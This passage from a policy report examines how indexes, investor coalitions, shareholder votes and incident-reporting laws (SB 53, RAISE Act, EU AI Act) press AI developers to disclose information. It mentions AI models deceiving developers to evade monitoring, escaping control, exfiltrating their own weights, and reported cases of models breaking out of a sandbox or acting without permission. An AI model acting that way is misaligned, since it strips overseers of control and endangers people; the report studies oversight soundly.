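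Bogen and colleagues suggest two changes that could make the answers more useful without a new law. Companies could state which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who did the audit and what it found. Governments could also take good reports into account when they buy AI systems, which would give Amazon a commercial reason to report again and Meta a reason to start. But if governments reward reports before anyone audits them, companies will have a stronger reason to make their practices sound better than they are.

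## Researchers' scored requests to AI developers

Organisations that completed the OECD's form objected when researchers proposed scoring their reports. Two other research projects score AI developers whether or not the companies agree. Both start by asking developers to disclose information, and can score a company that ignores the request. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives each developer up to 100 points for how much it discloses, and the AI Safety Index grades developers from A+ to F on how well they manage risk.

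### How the Transparency Index works

Foundation models are large AI models that companies can adapt to many uses. In 2023, researchers at Stanford and other American universities began scoring the developers of these models. One aim, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), was to encourage companies to share more information.

The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), uses 100 indicators, each a question about one kind of information and worth one point, with no partial credit. Thirty-four cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself and its risks, and 36 cover how people use it and what the developer does after release. The last group includes indicators on whether the developer discloses major security incidents and cases of misuse.

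In late April 2025 the researchers contacted 23 developers. Those that agreed to take part had four weeks to write a report covering every indicator, and could ask for up to two more weeks. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed 89 per cent of the time and settled the other cases by discussion. They checked whether a disclosure met the indicator's definition, but did not inspect companies to find out whether it was true.

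Each company then received a draft score, with reasons, and had a week to give an initial response. Many later exchanged long emails with the researchers or met them online. On average, companies clarified, corrected or otherwise updated their disclosures on 19 indicators and gained almost 10 points.

Only seven developers supplied a report. The researchers considered six others too important to leave out, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, so they compiled reports on them from public documents. They also had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources. On average, the agent found relevant material the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed material they had found on 8. Like the other seven, these six companies received draft scores that they could contest.

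The remaining ten developers received no score. Stability AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) did not respond, while Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Cohere and others declined. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. A third said this type of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to other businesses, although the three highest scorers all do so. Like Microsoft, xAI supplied no report, but it was scored and tied for last with 14 points.

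### One indicator from request to score

One indicator is whether a developer runs a public bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, and whether the scheme covers its flagship model. OpenAI had the chance to answer this in its own report. Anthropic supplied no report, so the researchers looked for what it had published about its scheme.

OpenAI received the point because it had described its bug bounty extensively. Anthropic also had a bug bounty but did not receive the point because it had not disclosed some of the key terms. It could have used the response period to publish those terms or show the researchers where to find them. The bug bounty indicator was one of only two on which OpenAI scored and Anthropic did not. Overall, Anthropic scored 46 and OpenAI 35.

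The point shows that OpenAI's terms are public. It doesn't measure how many flaws the scheme finds or how quickly OpenAI fixes them. A company can earn the point even if it makes researchers sign confidentiality agreements.

### Why scores rose and then fell

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers asked for a report | None | 19 | 23 |
| Reports supplied | None | 14 (74%) | 7 (30%) |
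| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Mean score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 55 new, 36 altered, 9 kept |

In 2023 the researchers used only information that companies had already published, though companies could contest their scores. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), they asked developers to write reports, and companies could earn points by including new information. Companies disclosed new information on an average of about 17 indicators each, which explains much of the 21-point rise in the mean score. Changes in which companies took part explain little of the rise, because the eight developers in both editions gained an average of 19 points.

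Several companies revealed substantial information for the first time, such as how much computing power they had used to train their models. Companies earned other points with less effort, for example by stating that they did not use human labour to create their training data.

The mean score fell by 17 points in 2025, but the two editions are hard to compare because the researchers made several indicators stricter. For example, a developer could previously earn a point by describing a few of its model's capabilities in general terms, but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

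The list of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined, averaging about 22 points. The nine developers that also appeared in 2024 averaged about 49, so leaving out the newcomers would roughly halve the fall. Fewer companies wrote their own reports, which probably lowered scores too, since researchers searching from outside can miss information.

Some companies became less open. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta published no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4, and that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Meta supplied a report to the researchers in both years, so a lack of response does not explain the fall. Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18, but the company had also stopped supplying a report, so its drop is harder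 to interpret.

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies are secretive partly because copyright lawsuits make it risky to describe their training data, and because they may regard their computing resources as a competitive advantage. IBM still earned all 34 points for what goes into a model, so disclosure is possible despite these pressures. But IBM had less to protect than a frontier developer, since it put the total cost of its model at about $10 million.

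### How the Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. The index is meant to assess how companies behave as well as what they disclose, so its evidence includes safety tests and news reports.

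A survey of about 35 questions fills some of the gaps. Most questions are multiple choice, and nearly half are about whistleblowing. Companies may skip questions, and the Institute warns them that it plans to publish their answers in full. The Institute emailed the survey on 20 April 2026 and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so companies had at most about six weeks to respond.

Seven outside experts then reviewed the evidence, each grading the domains that matched their expertise. They decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged their grades within each domain and then across domains, but it keeps the individual grades confidential. Its indicators also include bug bounties, but a company cannot find out how much its own scheme counted because the experts grade risk assessment as a whole.

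The Institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims. Its published method does not include giving companies a draft grade to contest. Showing companies a draft might have caught an apparent mistake in the published survey answers, where Google DeepMind's explanation of late changes to its Gemini 3.1 Pro model also appears in the column for OpenAI.

Five of the nine companies answered. xAI, which had answered earlier surveys, did not. Cumming (2025) reports in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five of eight companies took part in the previous edition. Two of the companies that answered, Google DeepMind and Z.ai, skipped the whistleblowing section by replying that nothing had changed since the year before.

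If a company does not answer the survey, the Institute still grades it, using public evidence, and publishes that it did not respond. Answering the survey is also one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so not answering can lower a grade directly.

### What the Safety Index found about incidents

The Institute looked for commitments to tell governments about serious incidents or dangerous capabilities. Companies' answers and published policies varied widely.

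| Company | Answered survey | Information-sharing grade | Commitment or duty to tell governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B+ | Procedures for identifying incidents and reporting them within legal deadlines |
| OpenAI | Yes | B- | No written policy of notifying an outside body when tests find an unacceptable risk |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | B- | Aims to share information if a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety |
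| Meta | Yes | D+ | Will summarise risks from internal use for authorities "as appropriate" |
| Z.ai | Yes | D | Chinese law requires reports of unlawful content and misuse |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D | The same Chinese law |
| xAI | No | D | None found |
| DeepSeek | No | D- | The same Chinese law |
| Mistral | No | D- | None found |

OpenAI's entry is based on its answer to a specific survey question. The Institute asked whether a formal policy required the company to notify authorities if tests showed that a model was too risky to release. OpenAI chose "no policy", which is much clearer than any answer it gave to the OECD's question about incidents.

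But the Institute's evidence sheet listed this answer under government notifications in general, without repeating the narrower question. An expert could have concluded that OpenAI had no policy of reporting anything to governments. OpenAI had told the OECD in 2025 that it shared incident information with regulators where the law required it, and both answers could be true.

The Institute also credits OpenAI and Anthropic with regularly publishing reports on people misusing their models. It lists nine from OpenAI since February 2024, although two link to the same report. These reports mainly describe what hackers and propagandists did. They show that a company is watching for misuse, but the company can publish them without admitting that its staff made a mistake or that a model acted against instructions.

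The Institute gives all four Frontier Model Forum members that it grades the same entry for sharing between companies, because the Forum does not identify contributors.

Five of the ten information-sharing indicators record whether a company joined or signed something. They cover the survey, the OECD's form, a European code of practice, a set of safety commitments from 2024 and a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The statement came from the Institute, so it is partly grading companies on whether they support its own campaign. The experts seem to have given signing the statement little weight, since Z.ai got a D even though its chief executive was the only company leader to sign.

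### What goes with better answers

Companies seem to disclose more when asked specific questions. The Transparency Index includes a question about the measures a developer takes to prevent theft of its model weights. At the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their weights had published nothing about how they were doing it. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their measures, and Wan and colleagues say that some did so because of the index. The comparison is rough because the two groups of companies differ, but it suggests that a company can say something useful about security when it is told how much detail to give.

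The evidence for draft scores is better, because it comes from the same companies answering the same questions a few weeks apart. Without the gains from that stage, the 2025 mean would have been about 31 instead of 41. Part of the gain came because companies pointed out information the researchers had overlooked, and a small part because the researchers made their scoring more consistent. Even so, companies had a strong reason to respond, since they could see in the draft exactly which points they were about to lose.

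Naming the companies that did not reply has had less visible success. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) separates the seven developers that supplied their own reports from the six that did not. All seven had also done so in 2024, so the 2025 request gained no new participants and lost half of the previous year's.

Comparing companies with their rivals may discourage very poor answers more than it encourages very good ones. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the 2025 Transparency Index all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

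Customers may give developers a reason to disclose more. Developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with about 30 for those that sell to both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has more reason to ask how the developer made it. IBM advertises its models by emphasizing trust and governance. This pattern fits Gal-Or and Ghose's economic model of sharing security information, in which firms disclose more when openness attracts customers.

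Repeating a request reveals changes, such as the halving of Meta's score, but it does not guarantee that companies will keep answering. The amount of work a response takes may matter more. Anthropic and Z.ai supplied no report for the 2025 Transparency Index, which would have required written responses on 100 indicators, but both later answered the Safety Index's short, mostly multiple-choice survey.

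This evidence does not prove what causes a company to disclose more. Developers that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for those that did not. But companies that agree to write a report may be more open to begin with, and the averages depend heavily on a few cases. Without IBM, the average for companies that wrote reports falls to 47. Anthropic, which did not supply a report, outscored four of the seven companies that did.

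Other pressures also changed between editions, including laws, lawsuits and companies' business plans. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* credited the improvement that year to the index "in tandem with other interventions". Changes in the Safety Index are also hard to attribute to one cause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the edition for which it did not answer the survey. But the experts had also criticised xAI over people using its Grok model to make sexual images of minors, so the unanswered survey may have had little to do with the fall.

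The Transparency Index could test the effect of sharing draft scores more rigorously, because it produces 1,300 separate scores as well as 13 totals. The researchers could first send each company its draft scores on a random half of the indicators. If disclosures improved more on that half, the drafts would be the likely cause. Companies could then see the other half before publication, so they could still contest any score.

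### Whether the scores reward paperwork

A developer can raise its score by publishing more documents without making its models any safer, just as good paperwork under Responsible Care does not guarantee good performance.

Wan and colleagues found that no company in the 2025 Transparency Index gave detailed figures for how much people used its flagship model. Yet Writer, which sells AI to businesses, earned full marks for usage data. Under the 2025 rules, a developer can earn a point by saying that it lacks some information and naming whoever has it, and Writer had disclosed that it lacked data from the businesses using its models. A regulator could learn from this honest answer whom to ask next, but someone who saw only the score would expect usage figures.

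Wan and colleagues accept part of the objection. They acknowledge that earlier editions awarded points for disclosures that "were not useful", and they tightened the indicators in response. For example, a company that says outsiders can reproduce its safety tests now has to publish the code and prompts. Only IBM met that standard for tests of its model's risks. Stricter definitions make it harder to score points with a vague answer, but a precise answer can still be false, and the scores still measure openness rather than safety.

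The Future of Life Institute makes good grades harder to obtain through paperwork alone by letting experts compare a company's documents with its record. Meta described a whistleblowing policy with broad protections, but the experts marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. Relying on expert judgment also makes the grades harder for outsiders to check, because they can't see how much each piece of evidence counted. The Institute concedes that poor transparency is often difficult to tell from poor safety, since companies control most of the evidence.

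Scoring could even discourage companies from disclosing incidents. In 2026 the Safety Index added an indicator for major safety incidents and how companies respond to them. It considers only incidents that have become public, so a company that discloses one may score lower than a rival that keeps its own secret. The experts can reduce this penalty by rewarding a good response, as they did when they credited Alibaba with properly addressing a case in which its AI had acted without permission.

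## Joint requests by investors for disclosure

Researchers who score AI developers can embarrass a company, but shareholders can vote against its directors or sell their shares. A single investor rarely owns enough of a large company to get its attention, so investors have made joint requests on climate and social issues since the early 2000s. Economists have measured the results across thousands of companies, far more than in any study of AI disclosure.

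### One questionnaire in many investors' names

Large investors created CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, in 2000, when companies had no general duty to publish their greenhouse gas emissions. Since 2002 it has sent companies an annual questionnaire about their emissions, climate risks and plans. Investors who sign the request get private access to the answers. CDP publishes the list of names, so a company can see which of its shareholders have signed.

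The number of investors behind the request has grown from 35 to 640, according to CDP's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025). More than 22,100 businesses disclosed through CDP in 2025, though some were responding to large companies they supply rather than to investors.

Cohen, Kadach and Ormazabal (2023), in *Institutional Investors, Climate Disclosure, and Carbon Emissions*, studied more than 7,000 listed companies in 51 countries from 2003 to 2020 to test whether the investors who sign CDP's requests influence which companies answer. Companies were more likely to answer when signatories owned more of their shares. This remained true when the researchers looked only at differences in ownership that were probably unrelated to a company's openness. Companies that answered also tended to cut their emissions afterwards.

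Evidence that the requests changed what companies do is weaker. In *Decarbonizing Institutional Investor Portfolios*, Atta-Darkua, Glossner and colleagues (2022) studied the investors' shareholdings from 2005 to 2019. Signatories cut the emissions attached to their portfolios about 2 percentage points faster than other investors. But most of that difference came from moving money into cleaner companies, which leaves the dirtier ones polluting under new owners. The researchers found some sign that signatories had influenced companies, but only among the 100 largest emitters and over three-year periods.

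The two studies are compatible, since a company that answers a questionnaire may cut its emissions for its own reasons. Together they suggest that a joint questionnaire is good at getting answers but much less reliable at changing what companies do.

Many companies still ignore CDP's disclosure requests, so CDP runs a separate campaign in which investors contact these companies directly. In the 2020 campaign, 206 of 1,025 companies (20 per cent) responded, according to CDP Turkey (2021). CDP's *Non-Disclosure Campaign* reports that companies are more than twice as likely to respond when investors contact them directly. However, investors choose which companies to contact and may pick those most likely to respond.

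### One investor leads and the others support

The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network founded with UN support in 2006, coordinates investors' private talks with companies. In its early projects, all the investors had equal responsibility. PRI began naming lead investors for some projects in 2010 and did so for nearly all new ones from mid-2012. The lead investor contacts the company, reports back to PRI and sometimes meets the company's managers in person. Supporting investors add their influence and give more limited help.

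*Coordinated Engagements* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2026) covers 31 of these projects, which began between 2007 and 2015. In total, 224 investors approached 960 listed companies in 63 countries. The average engagement (a series of talks with one company on one subject) involved 26 investors and lasted about two years.

PRI recorded whether each of 1,077 engagements succeeded. In many projects, it scored a company's policies, practices and disclosures before and after the talks, and counted any increase as a success. This is a low standard, because a company could meet it by publishing a new policy and changing little else.

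By that measure, 52.7 per cent of engagements succeeded. The rate was 72.6 per cent with a lead investor and 32.8 per cent without one. Most of this gap remained when Dimson and colleagues allowed for differences between the companies and investors involved.

| Feature of the investor group | Difference in success rate |
|---|---|
| It has a designated lead | 23 to 31 percentage points higher |
| Its lead comes from the company's own country | About 24 points higher than with a foreign lead |
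| Its lead owns a larger stake in the company | Higher |
| Its lead has led PRI projects before | Higher |
| The group as a whole owns a larger stake | Little difference |

On average, the investors in a group together owned only about 1.4 per cent of the company, too little to force it to act. A local lead investor probably helps by knowing the company and its managers. The advantage of a local lead was greatest in countries where foreigners struggle to get information about companies. A lead investor with a large stake has more reason to do the work that investors would otherwise be tempted to leave to others.

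Most projects with leads came later, so investors might have become better at persuading companies. Dimson and colleagues checked this by looking only at projects that began between January 2010 and May 2012, when PRI was using both methods. Having a lead still helped, though less. They also identified investors in the leaderless groups who resembled typical leads, and found that their presence made no significant difference. This suggests that a group has to appoint a capable investor as lead, rather than just include one.

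Success also depended on what investors asked about. No company in a 2012 project on forest footprints counted as a success, because the companies lacked the data that the reporting form required. AI developers may likewise have no figures to give if investors ask for incident counts before they have agreed on what to count.

### The investor coalition on ethical AI

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that compares companies' social and environmental performance, has applied this approach to AI. In September 2022, 32 investors managing $6.9 trillion began asking 44 technology companies to publish ethical principles for AI. Within a year and a half, 19 of the companies had published principles for the first time, according to the alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025).

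That is a good result for a voluntary request, but many other companies were doing the same. Among 100 large technology companies that the Alliance has followed since 2020, the number with AI principles rose from 14 in 2020 to 15 in 2021 and 30 by early 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which gave technology companies a new reason to say something about AI. Some companies told investors privately that the coalition had prompted or hastened their decision. The Alliance also reports that companies the investors contacted tended to be the ones that published, but it gives no figures comparing them with similar companies the investors did not contact.

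Principles are also among the easiest things to publish. In February 2024 the coalition began asking for more:

- who oversees AI within the company
- how the company applies its principles to particular products
- how it assesses the effects of AI on human rights, especially in high-risk uses

By November 2025 the coalition had 64 investors managing $11.3 trillion. Of the 76 companies they had contacted since 2022, 52 had responded and 31 had agreed to meet. In the Alliance's wider benchmark of 200 companies, the number with a committee responsible for AI ethics rose from 19 in 2023 to 41 in 2024. But few companies described how they assessed human rights effects, and a later benchmark covered by Sustainable Investor still found little information about this.

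The 68 per cent response rate includes companies that only acknowledged a message. Most of the largest AI developers on the list either did little more than that or did not reply.

| Developer | Response to the investors |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | Shared detailed information and gave access to its Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| Alphabet (Google) | A brief acknowledgement at most in the second phase |
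| Amazon | A brief acknowledgement at most in the second phase |
| Meta | None recorded |
| Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent | Responded |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Mistral and DeepSeek | Not on the coalition's list |

Meta, Apple and Nvidia responded to the Alliance's own researchers but gave the investors no recorded response. Other companies spoke only to the investors. A company may prefer a private conversation to a public score, or the reverse, so a request that fails through one channel is worth trying through the other.

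Microsoft has gone furthest in publishing an assessment of its effects on human rights. After shareholders objected to government agencies' use of its products, the company agreed to hire a law firm to investigate. The published assessment explains its methods and gives detailed findings. The shareholders had raised a specific concern and asked for a specific piece of work, so it was easier to check whether Microsoft complied than if they had asked for principles.

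### Votes at shareholder meetings

Investors whose private requests go unanswered can propose a resolution asking for a report. These resolutions are usually advisory, but a large vote against the board's advice is awkward for a company to ignore. AI resolutions have not come close to a majority at the big developers. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) found that average support at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 per cent in 2024 to 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 7.6 per cent in 2026. Part of the decline reflects a wider trend, as average support for all shareholder proposals at 100 of the largest US companies fell from 17.1 to 12.5 per cent in 2025, according to Fenwick & West's *2025 Proxy Results* (2025).

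| Company | What the resolution asked it to report on | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Meeting its climate commitments despite AI's energy use | 20.1% | 18.4% |
| Alphabet | Its climate goals | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| Alphabet | Its use of data to train AI | 12.3% | 12.2% |
| Meta | Its use of data to train AI | 9.9% | 10.2% |

At Alphabet in 2026, 9.3 per cent of shareholder votes were for a report on AI-generated misinformation, and 3.7 per cent were for giving the board's audit committee formal responsibility for AI. Shareholders did not ask in any of their AI resolutions how often Alphabet's models had failed or what the company had done about the failures.

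The companies usually answered that they already publish enough. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that all three gave this answer to the 2026 climate resolutions.

Founders' votes make support among other shareholders look weaker than it is. Larry Page and Sergey Brin control more than half of the votes at Alphabet through shares that carry ten votes each. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates the result without these ten-vote shares, assuming that their holders all sided with the board. On this estimate, support for the report on training data rises from 12.2 to 37.6 per cent, and for the climate report from 7.3 to 22.6 per cent, slightly above the vote at Amazon. Even then, most of the remaining votes went against each AI resolution.

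Getting a resolution onto the ballot has also become harder. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, used to review companies' requests to exclude resolutions. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve, and four still went to a vote. The SEC stopped these reviews for the 2026 season, and none of the seven resolutions Amazon tried to exclude reached the ballot.

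In September 2026 the SEC's chair proposed that the agency stop overseeing the shareholder proposal process and leave it to the states. CNA's *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* reported that Microsoft had agreed to keep its existing eligibility rules for another year. According to AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie*, Microsoft's shareholders vote on 8 December on four resolutions, including one on how the company checks for human rights risks. The board opposes all four.

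### What carries over to frontier developers

A stock market listing would give Anthropic's new shareholders very little power to demand disclosure. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported in October that the company's prospectus gives its seven co-founders, acting together, 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters, including shareholder proposals. They could therefore defeat a resolution that every other shareholder supported. A separate trust, set up to protect the company's public mission, elects most of the board. Investors who want safety information might do better to persuade the trust, whose trustees are meant to include people with expertise in AI safety.

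Investors have no easier way to press other developers for disclosure. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, recently listed its shares, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* says the listing concentrated power with Elon Musk. In December 2025, OpenAI was in the early stages of preparing a possible listing, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). While a developer is private, most investors who sign joint requests own none of its shares directly.

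Founder control matters less in private talks with companies than in shareholder votes. The investor groups that Dimson and colleagues studied held tiny stakes but succeeded about half the time. Amazon, Apple and Nvidia gave the ethical AI coalition little or nothing of what it asked for, even though no founder holds a majority of the votes at any of them.

The companies' commercial success may be a bigger obstacle. PRI's engagements succeeded more often at large companies whose sales were growing slowly and whose shares had done badly. The leading AI developers are large, but they are growing quickly and many investors are eager to buy in, so a few shareholders threatening to sell would put little pressure on them.

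Ignoring shareholders' concerns can still be expensive. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the issue at its meetings. A developer's managers may take a disclosure request more seriously if investors can connect it to a similar loss.

Dimson and colleagues' results suggest that one investor should lead the approach to each developer, preferably an investor from the developer's country with a substantial stake. For most frontier developers, that means an American investor. But in the United States, investors who agree to act together to influence a company may have to disclose their coordination publicly, which could discourage a suitable investor from leading. Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic and knows its technology well, but because the two also compete, Anthropic would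 have good reason to withhold details from Amazon that it could safely share with a pension fund.

Giving investors private access to a developer's answers, as CDP does for its signatories, could also cause problems once the developer is listed. US securities rules generally stop a listed company from giving important unpublished information to selected investors unless they agree to keep it confidential. Investors who agreed could not then legally trade on the information, so few fund managers would want to learn about a serious incident this way. They could more easily ask for something the company can publish, such as its rules for deciding which incidents to disclose.

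## Incident reporting to regulators in California, New York and the EU

Governments, unlike investors, can require developers to disclose incidents. California's SB 53 has required reports of the most serious AI incidents since 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require them from 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has imposed a similar duty since 2 August 2025, although the European Commission could not enforce it for the first year. All three laws mainly cover events that have already caused serious harm, so developers can legally keep quiet about many failures that others could learn from.

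### Which companies and events the laws cover

The two state laws define a frontier developer by computing power. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. New York's final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same threshold. The EU law applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the states' threshold.

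As of 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only companies publicly known to meet California's definition of a frontier developer, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). Others may have passed the computing-power threshold without disclosing how much they used.

California and New York require every frontier developer to report incidents, but they can fine only large developers for failing to do so. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. In January, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet this threshold. xAI has since become part of SpaceX and probably qualifies too, because its parent's revenue counts.

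The states define a "critical safety incident" in almost identical words, as any of four events:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour

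A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. If an unsupervised model did $900 million of damage in a cyberattack but hurt nobody, its developer would probably not have to tell California or New York.

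Under SB 53, a developer also doesn't have to report the theft of its weights unless the theft causes death or injury. The law's whistleblower section uses a broader definition that includes thefts that cause property damage, but that definition only helps decide which employees are protected.

The EU sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage. Under the definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to:

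- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper reports broad industry criticism that many of these terms are vague or undefined. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) makes the duty more concrete for general-purpose AI (GPAI). Following the Code is one way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that follow it must report, among other events, serious cybersecurity breaches, even if nobody is hurt. These breaches include the theft of model weights and cases where a model copies its own weights out of the company.

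| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Reportable event | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
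| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 72 hours from determining, or having good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred; 24 hours for imminent risk | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for cybersecurity breaches; 10 for deaths; 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risk, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent risk, a suitable authority | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
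| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Covered by the AI Act's confidentiality rules |
| Publication | Yearly anonymised summary from 1 January 2027 | Yearly anonymised summary from 1 January 2028 | The Code does not require publication of incident reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, for large developers only | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
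| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on this duty leaves out developers of general-purpose models. Companies under this duty normally have 15 days to report, but 10 if the system may have caused a death and two for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance*. A single event could therefore require one company to report the model and another to report the product built on it.

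### How a report would work

Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and interferes with machinery in a warehouse, killing a worker. The developer sells the model in California, New York and the EU, and discovers on 1 March 2027 that the model was responsible. It must tell New York by 4 March, the EU by 11 March and California by 16 March. If the agent is still putting lives at risk, both states also require the developer to notify a suitable authority within 24 hours.

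New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is the main difference between its law and California's, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March. The 72 hours can start before a company is certain that an incident has occurred, because the company only needs to have learned enough to reasonably believe that one has.

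Such short deadlines are manageable because the first report can be brief. The state forms cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved the company's internal use of a model. The first report under the Code covers more, including the harm, the chain of events and the company's response, but the developer can leave the root cause for later. The developer must then update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The states allow but don't require a developer to amend its first report, so they may never learn why the incident happened.

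People other than developers can also report incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes incident reporting systems as open to companies, users, victims and others who know of an incident. California and New York must accept reports from the public, though they have to review only those from developers. Developers that follow the EU Code must tell users and business customers about any direct reporting channels and look for incidents in the news, on social media and in research papers. These sources could reveal an incident that a company has missed or hidden, but they are unlikely to help when only the developer's own staff witnessed it.

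California can forward a confidential incident report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risk to trade secrets and security. New York's office must consider sending reports to the state's attorney general, who can sue the company for breaking the law. Neither state offers companies that report incidents a safe harbor like the one the Federal Aviation Administration gives pilots. The European Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that this principle has not yet been proven in practice.

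An American fine of $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of any large frontier developer's annual revenue. The fine alone may not persuade a developer to report if it expects disclosure to lead to a lawsuit costing much more. The EU's maximum fine is at least 15 times as high, and the Commission can also demand information, gain access to a model or order its recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

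### What developers can still keep to themselves

Near misses are the largest omission. In California and New York, a developer must report an event that harmed nobody only if its model used deception in the way the fourth definition describes. The EU Code does not require a separate report for a near miss, but the AI Office may learn of one in two other ways. A developer reporting a serious incident must include related patterns it has detected, such as earlier near misses. A developer must also revise its Model Report, which explains why a model's risks are acceptable, within a "reasonable amount of time" if a near miss materially undermines that explanation.

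*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, assessed 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026. It found that fewer than 30 per cent of them, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

SB 53's exclusion for testing covers only deception, and only in a test designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running when its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but that evaluation was measuring hacking skills. A developer would have to report a test in which it lost control of a model and someone died. The level of harm required is a greater barrier to reporting. According to Mission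 Local, a state official told a hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold".

A model partway through training may not yet have used enough computing power to count as a frontier model. Until it has, California encourages its developer to report incidents but does not require it. The EU Code covers serious incidents throughout a model's life, including training.

The laws do cover internal use, which matters because developers now rely on their own models to write code and carry out research. Large developers must send both states regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, by default every three months. However, neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what a developer should disclose about its internal models, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out. They propose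 questions such as:

- How long do models usually work without a human steering them?
- What share of the changes to the company's training systems does a human expert review?
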